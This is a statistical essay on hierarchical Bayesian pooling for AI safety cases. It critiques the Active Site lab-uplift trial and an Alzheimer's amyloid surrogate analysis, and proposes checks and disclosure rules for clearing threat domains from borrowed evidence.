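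When false clearance is by far the worse error, a developer can let alarming results from other domains block a clearance without letting reassuring ones count toward it. Ventz, Barry and colleagues describe a similar design for cancer drugs in *Bayesian Response-Adaptive Designs for Basket Trials*. It uses results from other cancers when deciding whether to abandon a drug, but only data from the cancer in question when deciding whether the drug works. Under this rule, the false clearance rate for D would be at most 2%, the rate in the unpooled analysis. However, the developer would clear a safe D no more than 40% of the time, and could not clear E until someone had studied it.

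## Judging two published analyses that borrowed across groups

A reviewer of a pooled analysis needs to know what the analysts pooled, what each group's own data showed, what borrowing changed, and which assumption produced the change. Two published analyses give enough detail to work this out. One pools results from the five laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial. The other pools data on seven Alzheimer's drugs to test whether a brain scan can stand in for patients' ability to function. The Alzheimer's analysis is closer to a safety case because it pools relations between a proxy and an outcome.

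### Five laboratory tasks in one trial

The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Only nine of the 153 novices did so, four with AI models and five without. Participants also attempted two other tasks, measuring small volumes with a pipette and measuring RNA. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted models to the results of all five tasks, which give much more data than the nine completions.

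The success rates in the next table come from Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The last column applies the shrinkage formula to the log odds ratios, with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 on the differences between tasks. This calculation simplifies the published model.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Odds ratio from the task's own data | Odds ratio after pooling |
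|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

None of the five differences is statistically significant. Pooling has the largest effect on cloning, where it turns a slight disadvantage for the AI group into an advantage. A reviewer should check whether the cloning data support that reversal. Some of the data do, because the AI group did better on every step of cloning except the last. About 29% of the AI group made at least one nearly correct piece of DNA, compared with 24% of the other group, but fewer people in the AI group produced both pieces without an error.

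Active Site also reports that the AI group did better on 16 of the 17 steps across all the tasks. These steps were not independent, because the same people attempted every task and had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. A few able people in one group could therefore raise its results on many steps at once. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about once in 7,000 trials, but the dependence between steps makes such a result more likely.

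### Comparing the four models

Hong and colleagues fitted four models. Two pool the effect of AI access across tasks, and two estimate it separately for each task. One model of each kind also gives every participant a skill level that affects all five tasks. Hong and colleagues chose among the four by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts one person's result on one task from all the other results. Scores closer to zero are better. The third column converts each score into the probability that the model typically gives to the observed result.

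| Model | Score | Typical probability of the actual result | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill levels, tasks pooled | −309.0 | 66.8% | 94.4 |
| Skill levels, tasks separate | −310.8 | 66.6% | 97.9 |
| No skill levels, tasks pooled | −362.7 | 62.2% | 7.2 |
| No skill levels, tasks separate | −364.9 | 62.1% | 10.0 |

Including skill levels improves the score by more than 50 points, but pooling improves it by only about two. So the data clearly show that some people were better at laboratory work than others, but barely favour a common distribution of AI effects over five separate ones. Other results also suggest differences in ability. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly double the odds of success at cell culture, while heavier use of the AI models did not predict success.

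The last column shows how strong the borrowing was. The simplest model has ten parameters, a baseline success rate and an AI effect for each of the five tasks, and pooling reduces the effective number to 7.2. The baselines range from 7% to 78%, too far apart for pooling to change them much, so most of the reduction must come from the AI effects, which count as about two separate effects instead of five.

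### What five tasks can show about a sixth

The trial's best-known modelled result is a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), predicted for a typical task that nobody in the trial attempted. Only the pooled models can make such a prediction.

Cross-validation doesn't test this prediction, because each held-out result comes from a task that other participants also attempted. A direct test would leave out a whole task and predict it from the other four. When cloning is left out, the simplified model with no differences between tasks predicts an odds ratio between 0.6 and 4.1, and the observed value was 0.8. The other tasks pass the same test, but the intervals are so wide that they would probably pass even if the effect of AI differed considerably between tasks.

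With five tasks, the prediction for a sixth also depends on the prior. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as weakly informative, so a reviewer has to look up the exact settings in the trial's public code. The simplified model shows how much those settings could affect the prediction.

| Half-normal prior on differences between tasks | 95% interval for the odds ratio on a sixth task |
|---|---|
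| Scale 0.2 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Scale 0.5 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Scale 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.8 |

The central estimate is 1.4 in every row, but the upper end of the interval rises from 2.4 to 3.8. The results of the five tasks are 2.7 times as probable if the tasks don't differ as they are if the standard deviation between tasks is 0.5, and that ratio is too small to decide between the two assumptions. The intervals are also slightly too narrow because the simplified model doesn't account for the same people attempting all five tasks.

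The figure of 1.42 also depends on how hard the sixth task is assumed to be. An odds ratio of 1.4 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.07 if 78% of people succeed unaided, as with pipetting, but 1.36 if 7% do, as with RNA measurement.

Hong and colleagues conclude that uplift on an average task is probably modest, because the interval excludes effects above 2.6-fold. That limit applies to one task, but an attacker has to complete a sequence of them. If success on three tasks were independent, a risk ratio of 1.42 on each would give 2.9 for the whole sequence, and 2.62 on each would give 18.

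Success on the three core tasks was far from independent in this trial. Multiplying the three success rates gives predicted completion rates for the sequence of 1.9% for people with AI models and 1.2% for the others. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, mostly because the same able people succeeded repeatedly. Multiplying the rates therefore overstates the uplift on the sequence by an unknown amount. A safety case that needs a limit for the whole sequence has to model the sequence directly, and with only nine completions that limit would be very uncertain.

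The trial's 1.4-fold figure is for success on a whole task, and Hong and colleagues used a separate model for progress through the steps. Accounts of the trial have already made it unclear what the estimate refers to. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in step-by-step advancement. Active Site's summary reports completion rates for the core sequence and then immediately gives a best estimate of 0.69 to 2.4 for uplift to the average novice, so a reader could easily take that range to be for the sequence.

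### Which tasks the estimate can cover

Exchangeability requires that the sixth task could have been one of the first five. Another standard procedure with the same cells and equipment might qualify. Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory would not, because the trial supplied both. The five tasks also differed in ways unrelated to AI. Participants could choose which available task to work on, and the organisers did not release the RNA measurement task until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. Some of the variation between tasks may therefore reflect timing rather than how much AI models help.

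*From Protocol to Pipette* raises a harder case, in which a novice designs an experiment with an AI model and trained staff or a robotic laboratory carry it out. The lack of manual skill that limited novices in this trial would no longer matter, so the roughly fourfold gain in the computer-based biology study might be a better guide. A distribution fitted to five hands-on tasks can't predict the result in that case, however many people attempted the tasks.

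The estimate is even less informative about other threat domains. METR acknowledges in its post that the trial directly addresses only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. The hierarchical model's spread is between biology tasks, so it doesn't estimate τ, the spread between domains.

Hong and colleagues also pooled treatment effects rather than proxy-outcome slopes. Everyone in the AI group could use the same set of models, so the trial gives only one point on the line relating benchmark scores to uplift in biology, which isn't enough to estimate the line's slope.

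### Brain scans as a proxy for slower dementia

Amyloid-beta is a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration licensed aducanumab, an antibody that clears it, by treating clearance as a proxy for clinical benefit. Critics objected that too little evidence supported this proxy. Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the proxy in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, using 39 comparisons of a treatment with a placebo from 23 trials of seven antibodies.

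For each comparison, the researchers related the drug's effect on amyloid, measured by brain scans, to its effect on a clinical rating of dementia, in which higher scores mean worse symptoms. They fitted three versions of the linear model that Daniels and Hughes had used for HIV drugs. The first used a single line for all seven drugs, the second used a separate line for each drug, and the third used the hierarchical model that Papanikos and colleagues had developed for classes of cancer drug. A positive slope means that larger reductions in amyloid go with slower decline.

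| Drug | Slope from its own trials | Slope after borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 2.09 (−1.48 to 5.54) | 1.64 (0.16 to 3.17) |
| Aducanumab | 5.57 (−0.82 to 11.82) | 2.17 (0.05 to 5.69) |
| All seven drugs, one line | 1.41 (0.60 to 2.21) | – |

The single line met the criteria well. Its intercept was −0.03, with an interval that included zero, and the residual variance was only 0.02. But none of the seven drugs showed a convincing relation in its own trials. With borrowing across drugs, the slopes for lecanemab and aducanumab had intervals above zero, and Ren and colleagues concluded that amyloid was a moderate proxy for these two drugs.

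### How the drug-level conclusion appeared

Borrowing moved both estimates towards zero, which on its own would make it harder to conclude that the slopes are positive. The conclusion changed because borrowing also narrowed the intervals by more than half. In the colorectal cancer data, pooling moved an interval enough to exclude zero but did not narrow it.

The published intervals suggest that about four-fifths of each drug-level estimate comes from trials of other drugs. Lecanemab's interval was 7.02 wide before borrowing and 3.01 after. Precision is proportional to one over the width squared, so lecanemab's own trials supplied about (3.01/7.02)² = 18% of the final precision. The same calculation gives 20% for aducanumab. As a check, using these weights to average each drug's own slope with the slope of 1.41 for all drugs gives 1.53 for lecanemab and 2.24 for aducanumab, close to the published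 1.64 and 2.17.

If the uncertainty is roughly normal, the drugs' own trials already gave an 88% probability that lecanemab's slope is positive and a 96% probability that aducanumab's is. Borrowing raised both to about 98%. For aducanumab, that is a small change, but it moved the lower end of the interval from −0.82 to 0.05. An analyst who reports only whether an interval excludes zero will make such a change look much more important than it is.

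The change in the size of aducanumab's slope matters more. For a dose that reduces the amyloid measure by 0.3 units, the slope from aducanumab's own trials predicts a benefit of 1.7 points on the dementia scale, but the slope after borrowing predicts only 0.65.

Predicting a smaller effect is cautious in medicine, where it means promising patients less, but it would be dangerous in a safety case because it could understate the risk. If a threat domain's own studies gave a slope of 5.57 and borrowing reduced it to 2.17, the predicted rise in uplift per benchmark point would fall by 61%. A reviewer who has learned from medical examples to regard shrinkage as conservative should therefore check which direction is safe.

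### Whether the drugs are alike enough

The antibodies bind to amyloid in different ways. Aducanumab and lecanemab bind selectively to clumps that are still soluble, solanezumab binds to single molecules, and bapineuzumab and crenezumab bind to any form. A pharmacologist would therefore probably object to treating them as exchangeable.

The interval for bapineuzumab's slope still included zero after borrowing, even though the drug had about as much trial data as lecanemab and aducanumab, if not more. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the relation may vary between drugs, although an inconclusive slope is weak evidence that the true slope is different. If the relation varies with the form of amyloid, the estimate for lecanemab should borrow mainly from aducanumab. But a group of two drugs would provide almost no information about how much the slopes vary within it.

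Another weakness of the single line is that it combines comparisons within each drug with comparisons between drugs, which can give different slopes. Suppose two AI models score 0 and 1 on a biology benchmark and both have a log odds ratio of 0.2, while two others score 3 and 4 on a comparable cyber benchmark and both have 1.4. Within each domain, uplift doesn't rise with the score. Yet the best-fitting single line through the four points has a slope of 0.36, because cyber has both higher scores and more uplift.

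Something similar could have contributed to the slope of 1.41. Aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab significantly reduced amyloid, while only 5 of the 22 comparisons for the other four drugs showed a significant reduction. If the drugs that cleared more amyloid also helped patients for other reasons, the line would slope upwards even if clearing more amyloid with the same drug gave no extra benefit.

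A hierarchical model with a separate intercept for each drug only partly solves this problem, because it pulls the intercepts towards each other. Adding each group's average proxy score as a second predictor lets the slope between groups differ from the slope within them.

Trials that test several doses are especially useful here because they allow comparisons within one drug. Higher doses of aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab cleared more amyloid, and the estimated clinical benefits also tended to be larger, though most were not significant. An equivalent AI trial would give one group of people a weaker model and a similar group a stronger one for the same task. Nine of the 23 Alzheimer's trials had more than one treatment group, whereas the Active Site trial had one AI group.

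Donanemab's interval for the slope included zero even after borrowing, although one of its trials found a significant clinical benefit. With so few trials, the analysis can't show whether more clearance by donanemab means more benefit, but that doesn't mean the drug is useless. Similarly, an inconclusive proxy-outcome slope in a threat domain is a reason not to rely on the benchmark, but it doesn't show that uplift is low.

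### How well the checks support the result

Ren and colleagues justify borrowing partly because the drugs share a target, and partly because the agencies that decide which treatments to fund usually have to assess one drug at a time. The hierarchical model gives them an estimate for each drug without assuming that every drug follows the same line. Several checks supported the general relation. It remained strong when they measured amyloid on a different scale or at the same time as the clinical outcome, and was moderate when they excluded six studies whose amyloid results they had converted from another scale.

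The relation was less reliable for other clinical outcomes. The slope's interval included both positive and negative values for the Mini Mental State Examination, a common test of memory and thinking, and the relation was weak for another cognitive test. The proxy may still be sound, because fewer trials reported these outcomes and the Mini Mental State Examination is known to miss subtle decline. But a reviewer can't assume that the strong result for one outcome holds for another.

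In cross-validation, 95% of the single line's prediction intervals contained the observed effect, as they should, while all of the hierarchical model's did. Ren and colleagues suspect that the hierarchical model's intervals were too wide because the drug-level estimates were so uncertain. The result could also be chance, since 39 independent and perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would all contain the observed effect about one time in seven. Either way, full coverage is poor evidence for borrowing, because very wide intervals can contain every observed effect.

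The partial exchangeability model gave similar results with slightly more uncertainty, which is some reassurance that the conclusion doesn't depend on forcing every drug into one distribution. But the simulations of cancer drug classes showed that such a model can leave a real outlier in the common group if the outlier has only a few trials. A stronger check would be to drop all of lecanemab's trials, predict their clinical results from the other six drugs, and repeat this for each drug.

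Ren and colleagues caution that the relation may not hold for new therapies, and they don't claim that clearing amyloid guarantees a benefit from any particular drug. The same caution applies to a threat domain without an anchor study, which is comparable to a new therapy.

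## Checking and reporting a pooled estimate in a safety case

Readers of the Active Site and Alzheimer's analyses have to work out themselves how much of each result came from other groups. A developer can spare reviewers that work by running a fixed series of checks and publishing all the results, including those that count against clearing a domain.

The closest official guidance comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers trials that borrow evidence from other studies, and a second document, on master protocols, covers basket trials. Both are drafts, and neither is binding, even on drug companies. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) stresses that the FDA not only allows Bayesian methods but also expects companies to justify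 their priors, state in advance what counts as success, and test how the design performs.

The checks below use the worked example, in which the developer has one study in each of domains A to D and none in E, and the harm threshold is a threefold uplift. Unless stated otherwise, the prior for τ is half-normal with scale 0.5.

### Checking the prior and its predictions

The first check, prior predictive simulation, needs no data. The analyst draws a common mean and a τ from their priors, uses them to draw a true uplift for each domain, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulated uplifts show what the model assumes before it is fitted to any study.

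The worked example used an unbounded uniform prior on the common mean, which can't be simulated. A normal prior centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, is a reasonable substitute. It gives any domain about a 16% chance of exceeding a threefold uplift. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for the common mean and a scale of 0.2 for τ, that chance would fall to about one in 400. The upper bound on a domain's uplift would be 1.8, so every domain would pass before anyone had run a study. A prior can also be too wide. With a uniform prior on τ from 0 to 10, the typical gap between two domains is more than 100-fold in half of the simulations.

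The analyst should then repeat the simulation for each domain using the other domains' results but not its own, to check whether it would pass on those alone. The FDA describes how this can happen in a trial on children. If a company used adult results at full weight, the adult data alone would usually meet the success criteria, and would often outweigh the results of the children's trial. Domain D has the same problem, since the studies of A, B and C alone give it an upper bound of 2.3, which is low enough to pass without any studies of its own. The FDA's usual remedy is to keep the prior centred on the adult result but widen it, which for threat domains means a larger τ.

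Next, the analyst leaves out all of a domain's anchors, predicts their results from the other domains, and compares the predictions with the actual results. Papanikos and colleagues left out one study at a time, which is an easier test because the other studies in the same class still inform the prediction.

Suppose D had three studies, each finding a fourfold uplift with a standard error of 0.3, and τ is 0.2. When the analyst leaves out any one of them, the 95% interval for its result runs from 1.3 to 5.2, so the prediction succeeds. When the analyst leaves out all three, the interval for each runs from 0.6 to 3.0, so all three predictions fail. Only leaving out all three shows how the model would do in a domain that nobody has studied.

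Passing the test can be weak evidence when a domain's study is small. For the actual study of D, the interval at τ = 0.2 runs from 0.4 to 4.9, which includes the observed 2.5. But if D's true uplift were fourfold, the result of a study this size would still fall inside the interval 63% of the time. Having few domains also weakens the test. If the model's intervals were so narrow that they contained only 70% of results, four independent predictions would all succeed about one time in four. A developer should therefore report the width of each interval as well as whether it contained the result.

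### Measuring how much the verdict depends on borrowing

A tipping-point analysis finds the value of an assumption at which the verdict changes. The analyst plots a domain's upper bound against τ, draws a horizontal line at the harm threshold, and marks where the two cross. For domain D, they cross at a τ of about 0.37, as given earlier. The plot should also show how probable each value of τ is, given the prior and the data.

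The check fails if the lines cross at a value of τ that experts find plausible, as they do for D. If D's study had found a 1.3-fold uplift with a standard error of 0.3, the bound would be only 2.1 even without pooling, so the lines would never cross and the developer wouldn't need to pool. The plot should cover the whole range of τ, since the bound doesn't always rise with τ.

The next check measures how much of an estimate comes from other domains. At τ = 0.2, the pooled estimate for D has a variance of 0.061, whereas D's study alone has a variance of 0.36. The pooled estimate is therefore as precise as 0.36 / 0.061 = 5.9 studies of D would be. The developer ran only one study of D, so the equivalent of 4.9 studies comes from the other domains.

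| τ | Share of D's precision from A, B and C | Borrowed evidence, in studies of D | D cleared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 18.8 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 83% | 4.9 | Yes |
| 0.37 | 64% | 1.8 | Tipping point |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | No |
| 1.0 | 21% | 0.3 | No |

At the tipping point in the table, the studies of A, B and C count as much as 1.8 studies of D itself, and the developer can clear D only by giving them at least that much weight. An expert can judge whether that is reasonable without knowing what τ is. Averaged over τ, the borrowed evidence counts as about 3.5 studies of D, or 78% of the total. For E, the borrowed share is 100% under any prior.

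The FDA recommends a similar measure, the effective sample size, which expresses a prior as an equivalent number of patients. In a hierarchical model the amount borrowed depends on how well the results agree, so the FDA wants companies to recalculate the effective sample size after the trial. It advises against using the rise in the false positive rate to measure borrowing, partly because that rate assumes the drug has no effect while the prior assumes it has one. However, in its draft on master protocols, the FDA still wants companies to evaluate false positives when a drug works in only some of the diseases.

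The last check removes each of the other domains in turn and recalculates the verdict.

| Studies used | Upper bound for D | Chance that D exceeds threefold |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Without A | 3.1 | 5.4% |
| Without B | just over 3 | 5.2% |
| Without C | 2.9 | 4.3% |

D is no longer cleared if either A or B is removed. A's study found a 1.3-fold uplift, close to the common mean, so removing it barely changes the estimate. But the three remaining domains are worse at ruling out large values of τ, which account for most of the risk. Removing data usually widens an interval, but reviewers still need to know if D's clearance depends on one study of a different kind of harm.

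### What a safety case should disclose

The first item is the anchor table, including the studies that the analyst left out and why. The FDA asks for such a list and an account of the steps taken to avoid picking favourable studies. For an AI developer, the favourable studies are those that found little uplift. The table should give raw counts where possible, so that a reviewer can recalculate the outcomes on another scale.

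The second item is the argument that the domains are similar. Under the FDA's test, results are exchangeable if someone who saw them without their labels could not guess which label belonged to which result. If a known factor would make the labels guessable, the analyst can add it to the model and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable. One such factor for threat domains is whether an AI agent can carry out the harmful act itself. With only four or five domains, the analyst can hardly estimate the effect of even one factor, so the argument has to come mainly from domain experts.

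The developer should also show that it fixed the priors and the clearance rule before seeing the results. The FDA notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing any results, including those to be borrowed. This is seldom possible for AI models, because many anchor studies are already public. A developer can still publish a dated plan before running the new model's benchmarks or a new anchor study.

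The unpooled estimate belongs in the same table as the pooled one, with the same prominence. The FDA likewise wants final reports to show results under different degrees of borrowing.

The developer should also report the simulated false clearance rate for a single dangerous domain among safe ones. The FDA suggests another figure that is easier to interpret, the probability that a decision is correct given that the trial reached it. Suppose, as in the earlier cost calculation, that D has a 10% chance of being a fourfold domain and is otherwise a 1.3-fold one. If the analyst fixes τ at 0.2 and clears D, the chance that D is dangerous falls only from 10% to 9.8%, so the clearance is almost no evidence that D is safe. The chance falls to about 4% with the half-normal prior, 1.2% with τ = 0.5, and 0.6% without pooling.

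Guidance on AI evaluation covers proxy scores more than outcomes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of questions that the test represents, and its interval is wider because the test contains only a sample of them. A safety case normally needs generalized accuracy, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the benchmark's questions.

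According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two anchors that seem well separated on the proxy scale may therefore give less information about the slope than they appear to. NIST fitted mixed models, which are close relatives of the hierarchical model, to results from 22 AI models. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but needed more assumptions, only some of which the data can test. NIST wants evaluators to state their statistical model and disclose those assumptions. This is sound advice for pooled anchors too, but following it wouldn't validate a proxy, because the work doesn't cover uplift in people.

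Finally, the developer should release its code, software versions and random seeds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. This is a problem for safety cases because the verdict depends on a number. Two analysts could agree that D's uplift is modest but disagree about whether its upper bound is 2.9 or 3.1.

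### An honest claim and a misleading one

Both of these invented statements describe the same analysis of D. The first is misleading:

> A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of four threat domains estimated that the model gives a 1.5-fold uplift in domain D, with a 95% upper bound of 2.5. The upper bound is below the harm threshold of 3, and this conclusion held under three different priors.

Every number in it is correct, and D passes under half-normal priors with scales of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. But a reader would assume that the estimate came mostly from studies of D, and would not learn that the only study of D found a much larger uplift.

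An honest version is longer:

> The only study of domain D found a 2.5-fold uplift, with a 95% upper bound of 6.6, which does not clear the domain. If D resembles domains A, B and C about as closely as our prior assumes, the estimate falls to 1.5 and the bound to 2.5. The other domains provide about 78% of that estimate's precision. The bound exceeds 3 if we leave out A or B, or if the between-domain standard deviation is above 0.37, which has about a one in six chance. In simulations, the same analysis cleared a domain with a true fourfold uplift 37% of the time. We have therefore not cleared D. Applying these results to other models, or to agents, requires more evidence.

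The last sentence follows the *Principles and Guidelines* template for trial results, which gives the population, task, comparison and period, and ends with the limits of the claim. A pooled claim also has to list the domains that supplied the evidence.

### Whether borrowed evidence can clear an unstudied domain

The argument for allowing borrowing is that results from related groups can be informative. Viele (2026), in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, points out that if a drug works in eight of nine diseases with a common biomarker, we should be more optimistic about the ninth. When companies sought to extend two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, to children, FDA reviewers accepted supporting analyses that borrowed information from adults. The disease progresses differently in children, but the reviewers judged the underlying biology similar enough.

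Some domains may also be too dangerous ever to have a realistic anchor study. If every domain needed one, a developer could never clear any model, however weak, and would probably turn to expert opinion instead. An expert's unstated comparison with other domains is harder to check than a published value of τ.

The FDA's examples don't go as far as clearing an unstudied domain, which has no stand-alone evidence. The children's analyses combined adult data with a trial in children. The FDA also expects companies to justify how much new data they will collect when they borrow. For basket trials, it says that separate analyses may often be the most appropriate, and that it may expect less borrowing and stronger stand-alone evidence when one part of the trial is the only adequate study of its patients.

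The calculated risk for such a domain also depends heavily on how the model assumes uplift is distributed across domains. In the worked example, the chance that E exceeds a threefold uplift is about 2.4%. Suppose instead that an analyst knew for certain that A to D were safe, but made no assumption about that distribution. If every proportion of dangerous domains was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next domain a 1/(n + 2) chance of being dangerous after n safe ones. That chance is one in six after four safe domains, and it takes 18 safe domains to reduce it to 5%.

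The hierarchical model gives a much lower figure because it also uses how far the other domains are below the threshold, and assumes that outliers of threefold or more are rare. The distances below the threshold are real information that Laplace's rule ignores. But four domains are too few to show how rare outliers are, and a safety case has to account for rare outliers. Even Viele warns that borrowing is riskiest when a drug works well in several diseases and fails in several others.

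The case against relying on the borrowed estimate is stronger when the decision is a full clearance. A small study gives the developer some chance of finding out that D is different, but it can't find this out for E without a study. The practical argument does support an intermediate option, which is to release the model with its safeguards for E switched on and state that E is untested. The developer then treats the borrowed estimate as a reason to expect low uplift, but doesn't rely on it as the only protection.

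### Rules for using a pooled estimate

Pooling may support a clearance when the domain meets all of these conditions:

- It has at least one anchor study of its own, with a similar kind of AI assistance and a proxy score close to the new model's. A study of a chatbot doesn't count for an agent.
- Its own studies supply at least half of the precision. Below that, the claim is mostly about other domains. The exact cut-off is a convention, and a developer could reasonably set a stricter one for more severe harms.
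- The upper bound stays below the harm threshold at every plausible τ, and when the analyst removes any one of the other domains.
- The false clearance rate for a lone dangerous domain is acceptable to someone other than the developer.

D meets only the first, and only if its study used the right kind of assistance. Under these rules, pooling will seldom change a verdict. It will mostly help a domain whose own study is reassuring but slightly too small, where wrongly assuming similarity also does the least damage.

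When a domain fails any of the conditions, the pooled estimate should only be used to rank priorities or raise alarms. Ranking is fairly safe because a mistake only changes the order in which the developer studies the domains, and a later study can correct it. An alarm is safe for a similar reason. If high uplift in other domains leads a developer to restrict a harmless one, the model is less useful until someone tests that domain. Neither use needs a precise τ. The developer should rank domains by their chance of exceeding the threshold, because ranking by pooled means alone will overlook the domains with the least data.

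A domain needs its own anchor before clearance if it lacks a barrier that kept uplift low in other domains, or if the AI model can now do work that people did in the earlier studies. Either condition is a specific reason to expect the relation found in earlier studies to fail, and more studies of other domains won't remove it. Domains whose verdict changes within the plausible range of τ also need their own anchors before clearance, and among these the next study should go to the one where a false clearance would do the most harm.
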